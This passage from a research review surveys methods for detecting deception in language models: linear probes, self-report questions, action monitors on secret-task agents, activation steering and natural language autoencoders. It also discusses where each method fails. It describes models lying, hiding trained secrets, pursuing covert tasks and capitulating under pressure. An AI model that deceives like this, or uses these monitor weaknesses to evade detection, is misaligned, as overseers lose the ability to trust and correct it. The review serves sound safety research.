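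A model that judges a transcript in the third person is barely reporting on itself, since any other model could read the same text. Even the near-perfect scores may partly show that a capable model can spot a false statement. GPT-5 decided the labels by reading the transcripts, so a model might agree with them simply because it reads well. Researchers could test whether self-report adds anything by putting the same questions to a different model of similar ability.

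*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a stricter definition of self-report. The report must be accurate, and the internal state must cause it through a process inside the model, so inferring the state from text the model has already written doesn't count. The model must also represent the state as its own, not just turn it directly into words. The researchers altered a model's activations without changing the text, then checked whether the model noticed the change and could say where it was. This gave them a known answer to compare with the report. A similar test for deception would require inserting an intention to deceive, which they could do only if they already knew which activations represent one.

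Models with hidden goals provide a better comparison between probes and self-reports, because the text of a denial doesn't show whether it is true. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes". These probabilities can distinguish lies from honest replies even if the model nearly always answers "Yes". For example, the probability of "No" might be 4% after a lie and 0.5% after an honest reply.

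Across eight models with hidden goals, this measure, which needs no training, had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe. However, the probe did better on some smaller models in the answer-key test and caught more unauthorised actions by AI agents.

The similar medians don't show that the two measures agree about individual replies. If each catches 90 of 100 lies, they might miss the same ten, or they might miss different ones and catch all 100 between them. Both also depend on how the model processes the same follow-up question, and the model computes its answer from the activations that the probe reads. An error in processing the question could therefore make both measures wrong.

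Cooney and colleagues asked models 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie, and trained a classifier on the probabilities of the answers. The classifier had a median AUROC of 0.93 when prompts told the models to lie, but only 0.62 on secrets the models were trained to keep. Their two probes also did worse on these secrets. This agreement could mean that trained lies are hard to detect, or that some of the models weren't knowingly lying.

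### Confusion and uncertainty

Researchers noticed disagreements between probes and answers well before they had models with hidden goals. Some took them as a sign that a model "knows" the truth and says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this idea on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared each model's answers to factual questions with those of a linear probe, and distinguished three ways in which the probe could do better:

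- **Confabulation.** The model gives a wrong answer confidently, while the probe is unsure.
- **Deception.** The model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues use the word only because earlier researchers did, and don't claim that the model intends to mislead.
- **Heterogeneity.** The model and the probe are each better on different questions.

Most disagreements were of the first or third kind. The second was common only in CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where the probe also made many mistakes. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 71.0% for the probe. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed this considerably, so GPT-J may have misinterpreted the prompt.

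The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model had been given none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. On four of the six combinations of model and dataset, averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's was more accurate than using the probe alone, which suggests that each had information the other lacked.

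These models are far weaker than current ones, which may well lie more often. But the distinction between lying and uncertainty still matters. If a probe assigns a 55% probability to a statement being false and the model asserts it anyway, uncertainty is a simpler explanation than deception.

### Comparing probes with actions

An agent's actions can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it says. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a second, secret task. Another language model labelled the steps in which the agent pursued the secret task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was clearer at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious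 steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large language model.

The researchers counted the steps before an agent began the secret task as negative examples, even though the secret instruction was already in its prompt. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too, so the test has some discriminant value. But the probe might still respond to unauthorised work rather than to a lie about it. Researchers could check this by including agents that do the same work and openly report it.

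Probes and behaviour can also change differently as models grow. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied models that change an answer when a user objects. In Qwen models, how well a linear probe could detect this tendency stayed flat up to 3 billion parameters and then jumped. Objections spoiled right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones, but this gap shrank smoothly over the same range of model sizes. If the probe had simply become better at detecting whatever makes larger models resist pressure, the two measures should have changed together.

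The probe's score then fell from 0.778 on the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.720 on the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model changed its answer in only 15.1% of conversations, which left 123 examples, so too little data may explain the fall. Deception researchers could face the same problem if better models lie less often.

### Adding and removing directions

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the model's activations. To add a direction *d* (scaled to length 1), they replace the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets the size of the change, and the model computes the rest of its answer from the result. To remove the direction, they subtract the part of *h* that lies along it, (*h*·*d*)*d*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), adding the direction with *α* = 2 gives (5, 4) and removing it gives (0, 4).

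Changing a model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same is like giving diazepam to a frustrated cow while leaving the food out of reach. Any change in behaviour must come from the change inside the model. But the new behaviour may have little to do with deception, just as a sedated cow's eyelids may droop for reasons unrelated to her mood.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

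They then removed equal-sized sets of features and counted how many answers changed. The middle column is an average over five runs. For the last column, they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Answers changed on new statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 5.9% | 8.5% |
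| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With a larger set of 54 shared features, 27% of answers changed. The features ranked high only for the probe changed fewer answers than the shared ones but had a larger effect on the probe's reading. A probe can therefore rely heavily on features that the model hardly uses for this decision. However, the gap is smaller on new statements, and even the features ranked high only for the probe had far more effect than random ones.

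Removing the shared features did not make Gemma more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, but the proportion of correct answers did not rise. The intervention apparently made Gemma more likely to say "False", whether or not that was right. Even before the intervention, Gemma gave the right answer 40% of the time despite its instructions, so many of its answers weren't lies to begin with.

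The researchers who gave cows diazepam also tested cows that had no frustration to relieve, but Tiwari and colleagues used only prompts that asked for wrong answers. If the same intervention corrected false answers under those prompts and left true answers unchanged under prompts that asked for honesty, that would be much stronger evidence that the features are related to lying.

A large dose of an intervention, like a large dose of a drug, can reduce a behaviour by impairing the subject's ability to do the task. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) altered an agent's activations before it decided whether to be honest. Without the intervention, half of the outcomes were honest. The honest share peaked at a dose of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further, but more of the outputs were invalid. Counting only lies would favour the higher dose, although it worked partly by stopping the agent from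 doing the task.

An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Jayabahu's probe read the secret value perfectly when the model lied to rivals. In two tests, small interventions along the probe's direction did not make the model tell rivals the truth more often, even with 1,000 trials at each strength. The model may not use that direction, or the interventions may have been too weak. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Outside deception research, *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a condition could be read from Gemma's activations but not used to steer the model's numerical answers.

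Interventions can disagree with self-reports too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models decide whether to accept evidence. Llama 3.1 8B accepted it 46.7% of the time, and replacing the relevant activations with those from another run reduced this to zero. Replacing only the part of those activations associated with what the model can put into words had no effect, but replacing the rest also reduced acceptance to zero. If deception works this way, a model could answer questions about its motives sincerely and still be wrong.

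### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. Activation oracles answer specific questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate.

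Natural language autoencoders train on reconstruction because they lack ground truth. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation of it directly. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that text can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. Suppose the copy of the model that writes explanations wrote "thinking about Paris" whenever the model was planning a lie, and the copy that reconstructs activations had learned to turn that phrase back into the right activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the explanation was false.

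Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other checks. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers compared such findings with results from other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. The correct answer is known in that test, but the result shows only that the explanations are useful to an investigator, and individual explanations could still be false.

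Some explanations of a model's activations are certainly false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that they make claims about the model's input that are demonstrably wrong, and that further training doesn't make this less common. Claims about the input are the easiest to verify because they can be checked against the text, whereas a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone can't be. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judged 1,517 claims about activations in a Qwen model individually, which is more informative than giving each explanation a single score. Even so, a claim could correctly describe information in an activation that the model never uses.

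Different tools also give different descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an oracle and an autoencoder to the same activations and found that their descriptions shared only a minority of the concepts they mentioned. The descriptions could both be accurate and emphasise different things. But the study also found that the explanations drew on the processing of the model that wrote them rather than the processing of the model under study. Agreement between the tools would also be weak evidence of accuracy if both filled gaps with the same plausible guess.

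Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A matrix for deception and role-play

Campbell and Fiske's matrix would put all these comparisons in one table. Measuring two traits (deception and role-play) by three methods (probes, self-report and behaviour) gives six scores, with 15 correlations between them. Three are between different measures of deception, three are between different measures of role-play, and nine are between a measure of deception and a measure of role-play. Researchers have studied some of these relationships, but they usually report an AUROC or a share of flagged replies rather than a correlation.

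| Comparison | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Deception probe and deceptive behaviour | Many studies, with results from worse than guessing to nearly perfect |
| Self-reported deception and deceptive behaviour | Hopkins and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues, with better results on larger models |
| Deception probe and self-reported deception | Hollinsworth and colleagues tested both on the same transcripts and found similar accuracy |
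| Deception probe and role-play behaviour | Gupta and colleagues found that one probe flagged 96% of a medieval peasant's honest replies and another flagged 4% |
| Deception probe and role-play probe | Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of deception probes and control probes formed separate clusters |
| Self-reported deception and role-play | Hints that models avoid breaking character |
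| Role-play measured in two or more ways | Apparently none |

The last row matters even to someone who cares only about deception. If a deception probe correlates weakly with a measure of role-play, the probe may not respond to role-play, or the measure may be poor. Researchers need a second measure of role-play to tell which.

Most studies use behaviour to decide which replies to call deceptive, so behaviour can't also serve as an independent check on the probe. Cooney and colleagues' translation task may avoid this problem, because the gender a model uses there is evidence of its belief separate from its denials. Researchers could check whether the probe gives higher scores to denials from models that act on the belief more often.

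*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix of this kind for the personality of language models. It compared a new questionnaire with a standard one. Both rely on self-report, so their agreement could come from the shared method. The study then compared the questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 replies and, as its title indicates, found a gap. The ratings came mainly from humans, because language models that judge text might share biases.

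A similar experiment on deception could use an agent that keeps a company's accounts. Half of its prompts would ask it to talk like a pirate. Half of those, and half of the rest, would give it a reason to hide a mistake. To measure deception, researchers could record whether the agent altered the accounts, ask it whether it had said anything untrue, and run a deception probe. To measure role-play, they could record whether it stopped talking like a pirate when a user had an urgent problem, ask it whether it had been speaking as a character, and run a probe trained on harmless role-play.

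The researchers would first have to check that the agent was deceptive about equally often with and without the accent. If it was, a good deception probe should agree with the other two measures of deception and be nearly unrelated to all three measures of role-play. The researchers could also look only at the honest replies in a pirate accent. If the deception probe and the self-report still rose and fell together, the two measures would probably share the same errors.
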